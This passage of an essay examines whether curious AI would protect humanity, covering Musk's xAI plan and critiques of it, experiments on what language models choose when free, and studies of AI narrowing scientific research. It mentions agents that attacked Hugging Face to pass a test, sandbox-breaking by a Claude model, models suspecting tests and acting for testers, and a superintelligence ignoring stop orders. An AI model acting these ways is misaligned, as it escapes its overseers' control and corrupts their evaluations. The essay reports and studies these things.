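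According to a summary of another interview on the website VoiceRank, he also says that AI scientists will be so fascinated by their origins that they will be motivated to protect life. This does not fit easily with the rest of his forecast, because if machines protect people only out of fascination, the protection ends once the machines have understood them.

### Musk's argument that curiosity would protect people

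In July 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI, Elon Musk said on Twitter Spaces that the safest way to build an AI was probably to make it as curious and truthful as possible. He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. He preferred this approach to programming morality into a machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

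Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, on a podcast with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. He said xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Understanding it requires existing and being intelligent, so he argued that a machine with this mission would want intelligence to survive and spread. In his view, the machine would be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity, which it could not find out if it had eliminated humanity.

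Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks, and that variety matters as well as quantity. He said that eliminating humanity would provide material for only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and the information associated with humanity would be lost.

This reply is strong because keeping people would take few resources and losing them would be irreversible, so a machine that does not yet know what it will want to ask about people has some reason to keep them. But Musk compares people only with rocks and identical robots. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that a machine that cared about variety could make its robots different from one another. It would compare humanity with the most interesting thing it could put in its place.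 Humans would have to be more interesting than that replacement, or at least use so few resources that the machine never bothered to compare them.

Even if humans won, they might not enjoy the result. Patel pointed out that humans study the universe without helping chimpanzees spread, and Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. In October 2026, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of parts of the conversation in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

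In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares a machine curious about humans to scientists curious about fruit flies, who usually harm the flies they study. Such a machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might find that it learns the most from people by keeping them in tanks.

A curious machine might also lose interest in people. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats, saw what happened, and went back to testing how long rats would struggle before they drowned. A machine might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation, which would take fewer resources than maintaining a planet for them. A defender of Musk could reply that a simulation leaves out whatever the machine has not yet understood about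 people, which is what it would most want to learn. This is a reason to keep some real people for a while, but not to keep all of them or to keep them happy. Schmidhuber's theory also counts against Musk, because a machine rewarded for progress has less and less reason to study people as it comes to understand them.

What a curious machine would do depends on its exact goal. Musk alternates between understanding the universe and finding it interesting, and Zvi points out that these are different goals. A machine whose only goal is to know where humanity is going could most easily be sure of the answer by making it "nowhere". Similarly, Alexander points out that a machine that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system could become completely certain by emptying the solar system.

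Compression progress avoids this disaster, since an empty solar system would be as boring as a dark room. It also avoids another that Alexander describes, in which a machine that equates interest with complexity replaces people with random noise. But he suspects that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something very dull to people would score extremely well. For compression progress this might be an endless supply of puzzles that other machines made to order, each just hard enough to be worth solving, which would leave the machine with little use for people.

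Developers would also have to give the machine the intended kind of curiosity. They can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many goals could produce that behaviour. Alexander imagines a machine that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune throughout its training, but is curious only about things that already exist. Once in power, it might forbid people to have children, because children would only make the existing world more complicated. A forum post, *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, argues that instilling maximal curiosity is essentially as hard as instilling human values, and would not give people a good outcome anyway.

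Musk acknowledges that his plan may not work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that it is better to make understanding the universe part of the mission than not to try. He also said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That is a sensible but separate instruction to care about people, and if Grok followed it, they would be safe whether or not Grok found them interesting.

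Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. People could order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it began to dissect them, whereas a machine with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to listen. Musk doubts that people will keep this control, because he does not think humans will control anything vastly more intelligent than they are. If he is right, an order to stop would eventually fail, and what the machine valued for its own sake would matter more.

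## What present AI systems do when they may choose

Schmidhuber and Musk predicted the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Existing language models are much weaker than those machines, but researchers can leave a model without a task, or offer it a choice between two tasks, and record what it does. In this section, a model "prefers" a task if it picks that task more often than the alternatives. The word does not imply that the model feels or wants anything.

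### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. During a cycle, it could store and retrieve notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly and never began a conversation. Its last response in each cycle became a private note to itself for the next cycle.

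In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In the other 11, it mainly studied itself, running experiments on its own behaviour in four and philosophizing about its own nature in seven.

One of the projects, by o3, was about ant colonies. Ants that find food lay a trail of scent, which other ants follow and strengthen, and programmers have copied this in algorithms that search for good routes through a network. The model proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to steer simulated ants away from bad routes. Over the next few cycles it wrote out the algorithm, worked through the mathematics for a network with two links, and argued that the negative scent could steer a learning machine away from dangerous actions. It then wrote a simulation in Python. It could not run the program, so it went through the steps in writing, found four bugs, and ended its last cycle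 with a plan to fix them. The idea was not entirely new, since Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding paths with a repellent and computer scientists had already tried similar penalties. But nobody had asked the model to do any of this, and it kept to one subject for all ten cycles.

In one of the self-experiments, Gemini predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It called this a "fascinating result" and decided to predict only the general kind of action it would take in future. A run of Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced. The model concluded that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship.

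The instructions gave the model a fairly strong hint to write about its own existence. They described it as "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles, and said that it must choose what to explore. Instructions that didn't describe the model's nature might have led to fewer philosophical essays. The shortage of tools probably had a similar effect, because a model with no library, laboratory or internet connection has little to observe except its own notes. The operator's answers also mattered. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic.

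GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their combined runs, and Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three of its runs, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider describes the consistent models as deterministic, but three runs per model are too few to establish that. A model that produced philosophy 70% of the time would still produce it in all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). He also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, close to zero, so repeated runs would tend to be similar anyway.

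No model asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue after its session ended. Omohundro's argument might lead us to expect such requests, since more computing power helps with nearly any goal. But these models had no score to improve or deadline to meet, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which had a test to pass.

### Choosing between two tasks

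Anthropic uses a more controlled method. It offers a model two tasks, asks it to complete the one it prefers, and repeats this with many different pairs. It then turns the choices into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. In the usual chess version, the chance that task A beats task B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two tasks. A task rated 200 points above another would win about 76% of the time. Ratings save a great deal of work, because 3,600 tasks make about 6.5 million possible pairs and the model needs to see only a small fraction of them.

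When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model's clearest preference was to avoid harmful tasks, such as designing a deadly virus. It had a milder preference for tasks that left it free to write anything, and a weak preference for easy tasks over hard ones. The subject of a task made no measurable difference. Its five favourites included a short poem about a philosophical concept, an art installation that lets visitors experience the senses of a non-human animal, and a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas.

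By April 2026 the results looked different. A system card is a company's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 were based on ordinary uses such as coding and editing. The other 430 included harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic it chose. Another language model scored every task on seven qualities, including harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty and agency (roughly, how much the task leaves to the model).

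Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with task difficulty than those of any other model in the comparison, and it was the only model with a statistically significant positive correlation between preference and agency. The correlation with difficulty seems to grow as models become more capable. In this set, harder tasks also tended to be more novel (a correlation of 0.76) and more complex (0.83), so Anthropic thinks the models prefer substantial tasks to trivial ones. However, a model that chooses the harder task in such a test gives up only the other request, while people often avoid a hard problem because it might take ten years of their lives.

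Mythos Preview's favourite tasks were close to human concerns. They included helping a worried owner understand a dog's abnormal blood tests, and advising an employee who had found that an executive was underreporting events from a drug trial. Another was to describe the model's nearest equivalent to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Requests to sabotage a customer's car and to script propaganda against a religious minority ranked near the bottom.

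Mythos Preview also favored tasks that involved inventing languages and imaginary worlds. When Anthropic varied these tasks, the model favored inventing new music, mathematics or ecosystems just as strongly, but favored writing a simple vocabulary list much less. It therefore seems to prefer complexity and novelty, whatever the subject.

In one comparison, Mythos Preview had to choose between two tasks Opus 4 had favoured, the art installation and the water filter. It chose the installation because it found it "genuinely captivating", although it considered the filter more useful. It often dismissed practical tasks as redundant, once remarking that "excellent resources already exist" from the World Health Organization and Engineers Without Borders. The existence of such resources is a fair reason not to write another guide to a well-understood device, but a weaker reason to choose the installation,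 since philosophers and artists have also produced a good deal of work on what it is like to be an animal.

Anthropic repeated the test with different wordings. When it asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging, for example, the ratings stayed close to the originals, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. When it asked which task was most helpful, the correlation was only 0.48, so one set of ratings explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. A hospital that let this model choose its own work might therefore get different work than if it told the model to be as helpful as possible.

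Anthropic has since released several more models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that the model welfare assessment in their system card contained "few surprises". Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's task preferences in the welfare assessment for that model, so the remark is a reason to doubt that preferences have changed dramatically. But the remark describes the whole assessment, so it does not establish whether the preference for hard tasks has kept growing.

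### Whether stated interests match behaviour

A model's stated interests might differ from the ones it pursues. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared three Claude models' stated interests with their later behavior. They first asked each model about its interests in three different ways, 100 times each. Claude Opus 4's answers changed with small differences in wording. When invited to talk about anything it liked, it often wrote about tidal pools and glowing sea creatures, and the most common keywords in its answers were "liminal" and "spaces". When asked what it would *most* like to talk about, the most common keywords were "consciousness" and "understanding".

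Next they built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters about the interests that the model had named. The others had coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four, Opus 4 could go wherever it liked for 20 minutes. In nine out of ten sessions it went first to the room that matched its stated interests. On average, 42% of the letters it read came from there, compared with the 25% that an even split would give. Even in the session that began elsewhere, it read more letters from that room than from any other. (One of the other nine ended early, when Opus 4 had read two letters from each room, announced that it had finished exploring, and began sending empty replies.)

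In some sessions the rooms cost or earned the model coins, and the room with its stated interests cost the most or paid the least. If a model still chooses that room, its stated preference is harder to dismiss as polite conversation. Tagliabue and Dung found that stated preferences and behaviour generally agreed, but only for certain models, and more closely in some conditions than in others.

However, the alternatives in this experiment were fairly unattractive. Someone who would rather discuss consciousness than do chores or listen to criticism may not be very interested in consciousness. Letters on an equally rich subject that the model had not named, such as medieval poetry, would have been a better comparison.

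Models' statements about themselves were less stable. Tagliabue and Dung gave them a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, then repeated it with irrelevant changes, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word. The answers were generally inconsistent across versions, although they did not vary at random. Reply format can also affect task ratings. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed across formats on which tasks they preferred to doing nothing, but the strength of some preferences depended on whether they answered freely or filled in a fixed structure.

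Anthropic found Mythos Preview more consistent when choosing between changes to its own treatment and chances to be helpful or prevent harm. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orderings, and the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. But the model chose a change to its treatment over a minor act of help more often when the question came from the company's "model welfare team" (more than 80% of the time) than when Anthropic asked plainly (59%).

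### An interest, an echo or a persona

These preferences might reflect human writing, a character that a company trained into the model, or an interest of the model's own. More than one of these explanations could be partly true.

Szeider thinks the behaviour in his study most plausibly comes from training on human text. People have written many stories about machines that wake up and wonder what they are, and a prompt that tells a machine it exists in cycles could be the opening of one. This fits the earlier argument that models may inherit human concerns from their training data. But all six models were presumably trained on many of the same stories, and GPT-5 never turned to philosophy while Opus 4.1 always did. Human writing therefore explains the source of the philosophy better than it explains the difference between models.

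Differences in later training could explain that. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave and treats its moral status as uncertain. Mythos Preview often expresses uncertainty about its own experiences. When Anthropic used influence functions to estimate which training examples most affected these statements, it frequently found examples about Claude's character that expressed the same uncertainty. Tagliabue and Dung had to exclude most of the commercial models they tried from the questionnaire because the models refused to answer up to 80–100% of the time. They blame the refusals on training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms.

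Training can give a model a persona that nobody planned. Mythos Preview requested changes in its own treatment that Anthropic says it did not directly train the model to prefer. A company's house style also doesn't fully explain how its models behave, since Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 behaved differently in Szeider's study.

Models can also take on a character from whatever text they have just read. Szeider gave the record of each finished run to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself 1 after reading the records of its own runs, but an average of 9.3 after reading those of Claude Sonnet 4. Self-reports that change this much are poor evidence of a model's inner life, however sincere each one sounds.

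Mythos Preview's choices between tasks are better evidence that a model has interests of its own. The choices stayed similar under most wordings, favored complex and novel tasks across several subjects, and often differed from what the model judged most helpful. A persona trained only to be helpful would choose the tasks it judged most helpful. Anthropic also measured patterns of activity inside the model that it associates with emotion words. The patterns for "awestruck" and "amazed" were stronger for preferred tasks, and those for "indifferent" and "resigned" were weaker. Across the four models Anthropic examined this way, preferred tasks were linked more reliably to patterns for intense emotions than to patterns for pleasant ones. But a company can train a model to be curious as well as helpful, and a model playing a curious character might have much the same internal patterns.

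The origin of an interest does not settle whether it is the model's own. A cellist who took up the instrument only because her parents played it may still practise every day long after they have died. Whether the model keeps returning to a subject when circumstances change, and whether it gives up anything to do so, matter more for predicting its research agenda than where the interest came from.

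Developers could tell these explanations apart by testing a model before and after its character training. If the model already favours questions about its own nature before that training, the preference likely comes from human writing; if it appears only afterwards, it likely comes from the training. The comparison would need care, because a model at the earlier stage continues texts and does not reliably answer questions. Developers could also train copies of one model to have different characters, such as a philosopher and a plumber, or leave stories about conscious machines out of the training text.

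To test whether a model has interests that persist when its role changes, researchers could give it several weeks, real tools and a limited budget. Halfway through, they could change the character described in its instructions and see whether it kept spending its budget on the same problems. Szeider's ten cycles and Tagliabue and Dung's 20-minute sessions were much too short for this. Neither experiment asked a model to choose a hypothesis within a scientific field, which some research agents now do.

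### Later models and superintelligence

Results from 2025 may no longer apply to current models. Opus 4 weakly preferred easy tasks, and within a year Mythos Preview clearly preferred hard ones, though Anthropic had also changed the set of tasks.

Newer models could also do more with their freedom. In Szeider's study, o3 could not run its own simulation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Fable 5.2 had completed a calculation about black holes in very small universes that physicists had started in 2003 and found too laborious to finish. That sounds like an attention-limited problem. The model worked largely on its own, but Anthropic claims only that it solved the problem, not that it chose it.

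A taste for novelty helps a researcher only if they can judge well what is new. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. If such a model chose its own research, it might spend a lot of time on small variations that it mistook for discoveries, as o3 perhaps did with its ants.

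Free-choice experiments are also becoming harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic told customers that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model told to do whatever it likes has good reason to suspect that it is being tested, because people who pay for computing time rarely use it that way. If it does suspect a test, it may choose what it expects the testers to approve of.

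The results are an even weaker guide to a superintelligence. Present models learned mostly from human text and then from further training by a company, while a superintelligence might learn much more from solving problems that no person had written about. It would also have reasons to study physics, chip design or its own workings that a model with ten cycles and a set of notes mostly lacks. If its developers built it from a model like Mythos Preview, some of that model's preferences might survive, but nobody has tested whether they would last through that much further training.

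## Whether AI widens or narrows the range of research

Even if every AI system preferred novel problems, science as a whole could become less varied. A thousand laboratories that ask the same model for ideas may get similar ideas, and each may think its own is original. To learn whether AI widens or narrows research, we need to look at many scientists or many agents together.

### Natural scientists who use AI

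*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model read the titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 papers that used AI. A second program represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The team then drew batches of papers that used AI and batches of papers that didn't, and measured how wide a region each batch covered.

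The median width was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. The AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Some of this difference may come from wording, since abstracts that mention neural networks will resemble one another a little whatever their subject.

These figures come from comparing two groups of papers, so they do not show that a scientist who takes up AI goes on to study fewer topics, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Papers that used AI were also less than 1% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole yet. The overall range would shrink only if scientists wrote these papers instead of studying other topics, rather than in addition to their other work. AI might draw them away from other topics, because scientists who use it publish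 about three times as many papers as those who do not, receive nearly five times as many citations and lead their first project more than a year earlier.

The amount of available data seems to explain much of the pattern. Researchers used far more AI on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, early impact and funding had almost no relation to AI use. Research on how the first living cells formed, for example, has little data to train a program on. Most of the AI in these papers was of older kinds, such as image classifiers, and the results for language models are preliminary. A model that can reason about a question from a few observations might depend less on large datasets.

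Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. The work that cited an AI paper was slightly more varied than usual, so individual AI papers did not lead to narrow research. Many scientists seem to have started from the same few popular papers and then taken little notice of one another. Some ended up doing nearly the same work. Such overlap can show whether a result holds up, but scientists who do not know about each other's work are unlikely to compare results.

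### An experiment with 936 agents

People chose the topics of the papers in that dataset. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, made more of the choices in a later experiment on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss new papers. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents. People set the broad themes and budgets and chose the models. The agents chose hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and published 936 studies. All the work was computational, and much of it was about language models.

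According to Times Higher Education, only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of a comparison group of human papers. The agents covered a similar range of topics to the humans, so this was a different kind of narrowing from the one Hao and colleagues found. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models that anyone can download and minor variations on existing tests.

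Some of the gap may be due to the experimental conditions. Small models are cheap to run, so an agent with a limited budget had a good reason to choose one. Each agent also typically took a single study from the reading stage to publication, whereas a human researcher can drop a dull project, and the human papers in the comparison were those somebody thought worth posting.

*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) also reports that two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers against similar human ones without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the human papers scored 7.45 for novelty and 7.34 for significance, compared with 7.05 and 7.04 for the agents' papers. These gaps are much smaller than the one between 89% and 20%. A judge may give a competent variation on an old test a 7 for novelty, even though it would not count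 as new in a yes-or-no classification.

The judges gave the agents 9.02 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the humans, but a paper can seem rigorous and still rest on faulty code. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important criticisms prompted a check of the code and data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. The agents often corrected themselves in public and reported failures as readily as successes. The experiment's report has not been peer-reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

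### Six days on an open question

The alphaXiv comparison judged finished papers, so it is hard to tell whether the agents lacked new ideas or abandoned them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed the work as it happened. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model for tables of data is facing unfamiliar data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work.

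They rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the literature reviews impressed them, and they noticed that the agent's early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. In each run, the agent started with its most ambitious idea and tested it on a small or artificial dataset. When the result was poor, it moved on to something safer, and it had abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours both times. In the run on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

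AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and it finished both runs with more than half of its model budget unspent. Human scientists also retreat to safe experiments, but concern for a career can't explain why the agent did.

The agent therefore seems to have lost its most original ideas during the work. In the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, some of Kirgis's co-authors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agent became locked into its early conclusions and could not make use of criticism. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

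Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers. The team acknowledges being known for a particular position in the debate about rapid AI progress, and says it recruited collaborators who did not all share that position. It plans to repeat the test with newer models.

The wording of a request can also strongly affect which questions an agent proposes. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system that starts from a recent technology, looks for problems in other fields, and asks a different model to criticise its candidate questions. The instructions described the research area in only a sentence or two, but in 13 trial runs the candidate questions changed a great deal when Fujimura reworded that description. If so little text can change what an agent studies, people might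 be able to direct it towards questions that others overlook.

### Cognitive availability

To do that, they need a way to measure what others overlook. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and called this the availability heuristic. Whole fields may do something similar. An idea's cognitive availability is how likely existing researchers are to think of it, given their past work.

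A valuable idea may not be available to researchers if few of them know all the work it depends on. In an old example, the information scientist Donald Swanson noticed that one body of research linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, and another found that fish oil thins blood. Together they suggested that fish oil might relieve the disorder, but hardly anyone was familiar with both. Experiments later supported several of the hypotheses Swanson found this way.

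Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, estimated which materials scientists in a field are likely to know about. (James Evans also worked on the study of 41.3 million papers.) Suppose the aim is to find ferroelectric materials, meaning those whose polarisation an electric field can reverse. Their program picks a random paper that mentions ferroelectricity, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on. If these random walks often reach a compound, someone who works on ferroelectricity has probably come across it or knows a colleague who has. If two fields share no scientists, the walks rarely cross from one to the other.

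The walks were good at predicting what scientists would do next. Their predictions of which materials researchers would link to valuable electrical properties were about twice as precise as those of an earlier method that used only the text of papers. For COVID-19, between 36% and 38% of the treatments and vaccines identified by the walks entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for a text-only method. One of these was the hormone progesterone, which researchers tested partly because fewer women than men were dying. The walks had passed through many of the papers that those researchers later cited.

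A program that predicts what scientists will do next can help them do it sooner, but it will not take their research in a new direction. Sourati and Evans therefore scored each material for scientific plausibility and for distance from human experts, and combined the two scores using an adjustable number, β. A negative β favours the materials that experts are most likely to study. When β is zero, the distance score has no effect. A positive β favours materials further from the experts, and Sourati and Evans called these suggestions "alien".

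The alien suggestions were checked against physical calculations that played no part in the ranking. As β rose, scientists became less likely to discover and publish the suggested materials, but the materials' calculated ability to convert heat into electricity stayed high for all but the most alien. This is fairly good evidence that people overlook promising materials for reasons unrelated to the materials themselves. The evidence would be stronger if chemists had made some of the materials and measured their performance.

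Most of the materials these methods look for are attention-limited, since a chemist who heard the suggestion could test it. Sourati and Evans also propose searching for hypotheses too complex for people to conceive or search through, such as combinations of many drugs, which would extend the approach to capacity-limited problems.

### Ranking three million combinations

The random walks work less well in AI research, where scientists publish so widely that a couple of steps connect nearly any two ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) replaces the walks with models that learn from the researchers' publications. The study used 16,068 papers about language models from major conferences.

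The team first had a language model summarise the methods in each paper and split the summary into short statements, each describing one technique and its purpose. A clustering program grouped statements that expressed the same idea in different words. This left 273 groups, which the team calls idea atoms. A typical paper contains three or four. There are 3,353,896 ways to choose three of the 273 atoms, each a possible direction for research.

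A coherence model then scores how well the atoms in a combination go together. It learns to predict each atom in a paper from the others, much as a language model predicts words. For a set S of n atoms, a₁ to aₙ, the coherence is

C(S) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each atom after seeing those before it. The score is high if the atoms could plausibly appear together in one paper.

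An availability model scores whether researchers are in a position to think of the combination. It is trained to match part of the list of atoms an author has used with the rest of that list, so it learns which ideas tend to belong to one person's work, even if that person has never combined them. To score a new combination, it finds the authors whose work is most similar to it and takes the median similarity, A(S). The median prevents one researcher with unusually wide interests from making an idea look available to a whole community. Unavailability, U(S), is −A(S).

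The two scores have different scales, so the program converts each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all the candidates. The final ranking is

F(S) = (1 − β) × z(coherence) + β × z(unavailability)

with β between 0 and 1. In this invented example, the popular combination joins three techniques that researchers often use together, the unusual one joins techniques that fit together but belong to different groups of researchers, and the muddled one makes little sense.

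| Combination | z(coherence) | z(unavailability) | F at β = 0.2 | F at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Unusual | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Muddled | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.20 | 0.80 |

The popular combination ranks first at β = 0.2 and the unusual one at β = 0.7. Above about 0.76, the muddled one ranks first, because people are unlikely to propose it. Artiles and colleagues tried a range of values and used 0.7 to generate ideas. The program can score all 3.35 million combinations in under 15 minutes, and a language model then writes up the highest-scoring ones as short proposals.

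### Predicting the papers of 2025

To test the method, the team rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025. This produced 191 atoms and 1,143,135 combinations of three, and the team kept the 10,000 highest-ranked combinations. They then checked this list for 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025. A random list of the same length would have contained about 21. With β at 0, the program's list contained 762, which is 35.9 times as many.

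This is impressive as a forecast, but at β = 0 the ranking ignores availability, so the result shows only that the program can predict what AI researchers are likely to publish. Most of the 762 were not new, since their atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper, and only 29 were strictly new. When the team raised β to 0.4, the total fell to 453 but the number of strictly new combinations rose to 40, or 3.24 times chance. Even this list missed 97% of the 1,411 strictly new combinations. At β = 0.9 the program found none of the 2,424.

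Some individual cases are more striking. One 2025 paper proposed a way to decide which parts of a small model's draft a larger model should accept, which speeds up text generation. A reviewer called the approach novel. The paper's combination of atoms ranked 1,489th at β = 0 and first at β = 0.5. But with more than two thousand targets and eleven values of β, a few successes like this are to be expected.

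The test is also limited because it counts a suggestion as a success only if people published it within a year, and an idea that is truly unavailable to people should not turn up so soon. Artiles and colleagues call the test an early proxy and say it will take years to see whether the overlooked ideas become productive.

They also tested the availability score directly, on authors who first appeared in the data in 2025. The model had to match each author with three ideas that the author had used in separate papers but never combined. It ranked the right match above a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. So the score partly measures what is within a researcher's reach, though not very precisely.

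### Variety and quality

The evidence for greater variety is clearer. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 combinations of atoms, one at a time, and counted repeated or overlapping choices as less than a full idea each. By this measure, Claude produced 56.5 distinct ideas, while their own program produced 225.2. Much of Claude's repetition came from being asked separately each time. When it produced all 300 in one go and could see its earlier suggestions, its score rose to 197.9. A laboratory can therefore get a good deal of variety by asking for a long list, but this does not help if a thousand laboratories each ask for one idea.

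Random combinations were the most varied, at 250.4, but variety is worth little unless the ideas are also good. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas from each source. The program's ideas and Claude's tied at 4.03, and the random ones scored 3.75. With so few ratings, that gap is too small to show that the program's ideas are better than random ones. Larger comparisons favoured the program, but a language model judged them. The company that funded the work sells tools for finding research ideas, and two members of the team founded it.

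The team also had an automated system develop ten ideas from each source into research reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of the ten resulting reports were. None of the program's ideas or reports was about interpretability. The sample is small, but the drift in Claude's reports resembles what Kirgis and colleagues saw when their agent gave up its ambitious hypotheses. The comparison between the two sources also suggests that an unusual idea can stay unusual as it is developed, at least when it starts far enough from the familiar subject.

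### Who decides to avoid the crowd

People wrote the formula these programs use and chose the value of β, so the programs do not prefer unusual questions in the way that Claude Mythos Preview seems to prefer difficult tasks. In Sourati and Evans's version, changing β from positive to negative turns a program that avoids the crowd into one that imitates it, with the same data and knowledge of materials. Whether such a system widens the range of research depends on that setting, and a company that earns more from predictable results may choose the negative one.

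The formula also limits how unusual an idea can be. Every suggestion combines published techniques, so the program could not propose an atom missing from its list. It also treats a combination as coherent if it resembles those in existing papers. A proposal that would overturn the field's assumptions might not resemble any of them, so the program would probably rank it with the incoherent combinations.

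Researchers may also have avoided a combination because they considered it dangerous or unethical, and the availability score cannot distinguish such combinations from ones they overlooked. Artiles and colleagues therefore advise against using the method without a separate safety analysis in fields whose results could cause serious harm.

### Whether prediction can produce new concepts

Many people suspect that this limit applies to language models in general. A model that learns by predicting human texts favours what people tend to write. A new concept does not appear in any existing text, so introducing one would usually be a bad prediction. On this view, a model can rearrange what people already think but will not add to it. Most of the evidence so far fits, including the minor variations in the alphaXiv studies and Claude's repetitive suggestions. Hao and colleagues add that major discoveries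 have most often come from new ways of observing nature, which a system that only analyses existing data lacks.

A model trained to predict text can still give answers other than the most predictable one. It can generate thousands of unlikely candidates, test them and keep the ones that work. Developers also train models further by rewarding correct solutions, whether or not a person would have written them. No mathematician had published the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that an OpenAI model found. A fifth of the agents' studies on alphaXiv introduced something judged genuinely new, though this may have been a method or problem setting rather than a concept.

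Combining old ideas also leaves room for new concepts. Darwin formed the term "natural selection" from two old words. A list of 273 techniques cannot express a concept from outside the list, but ordinary language can define almost anything, so a system that writes sentences can state a concept that nobody has stated before.

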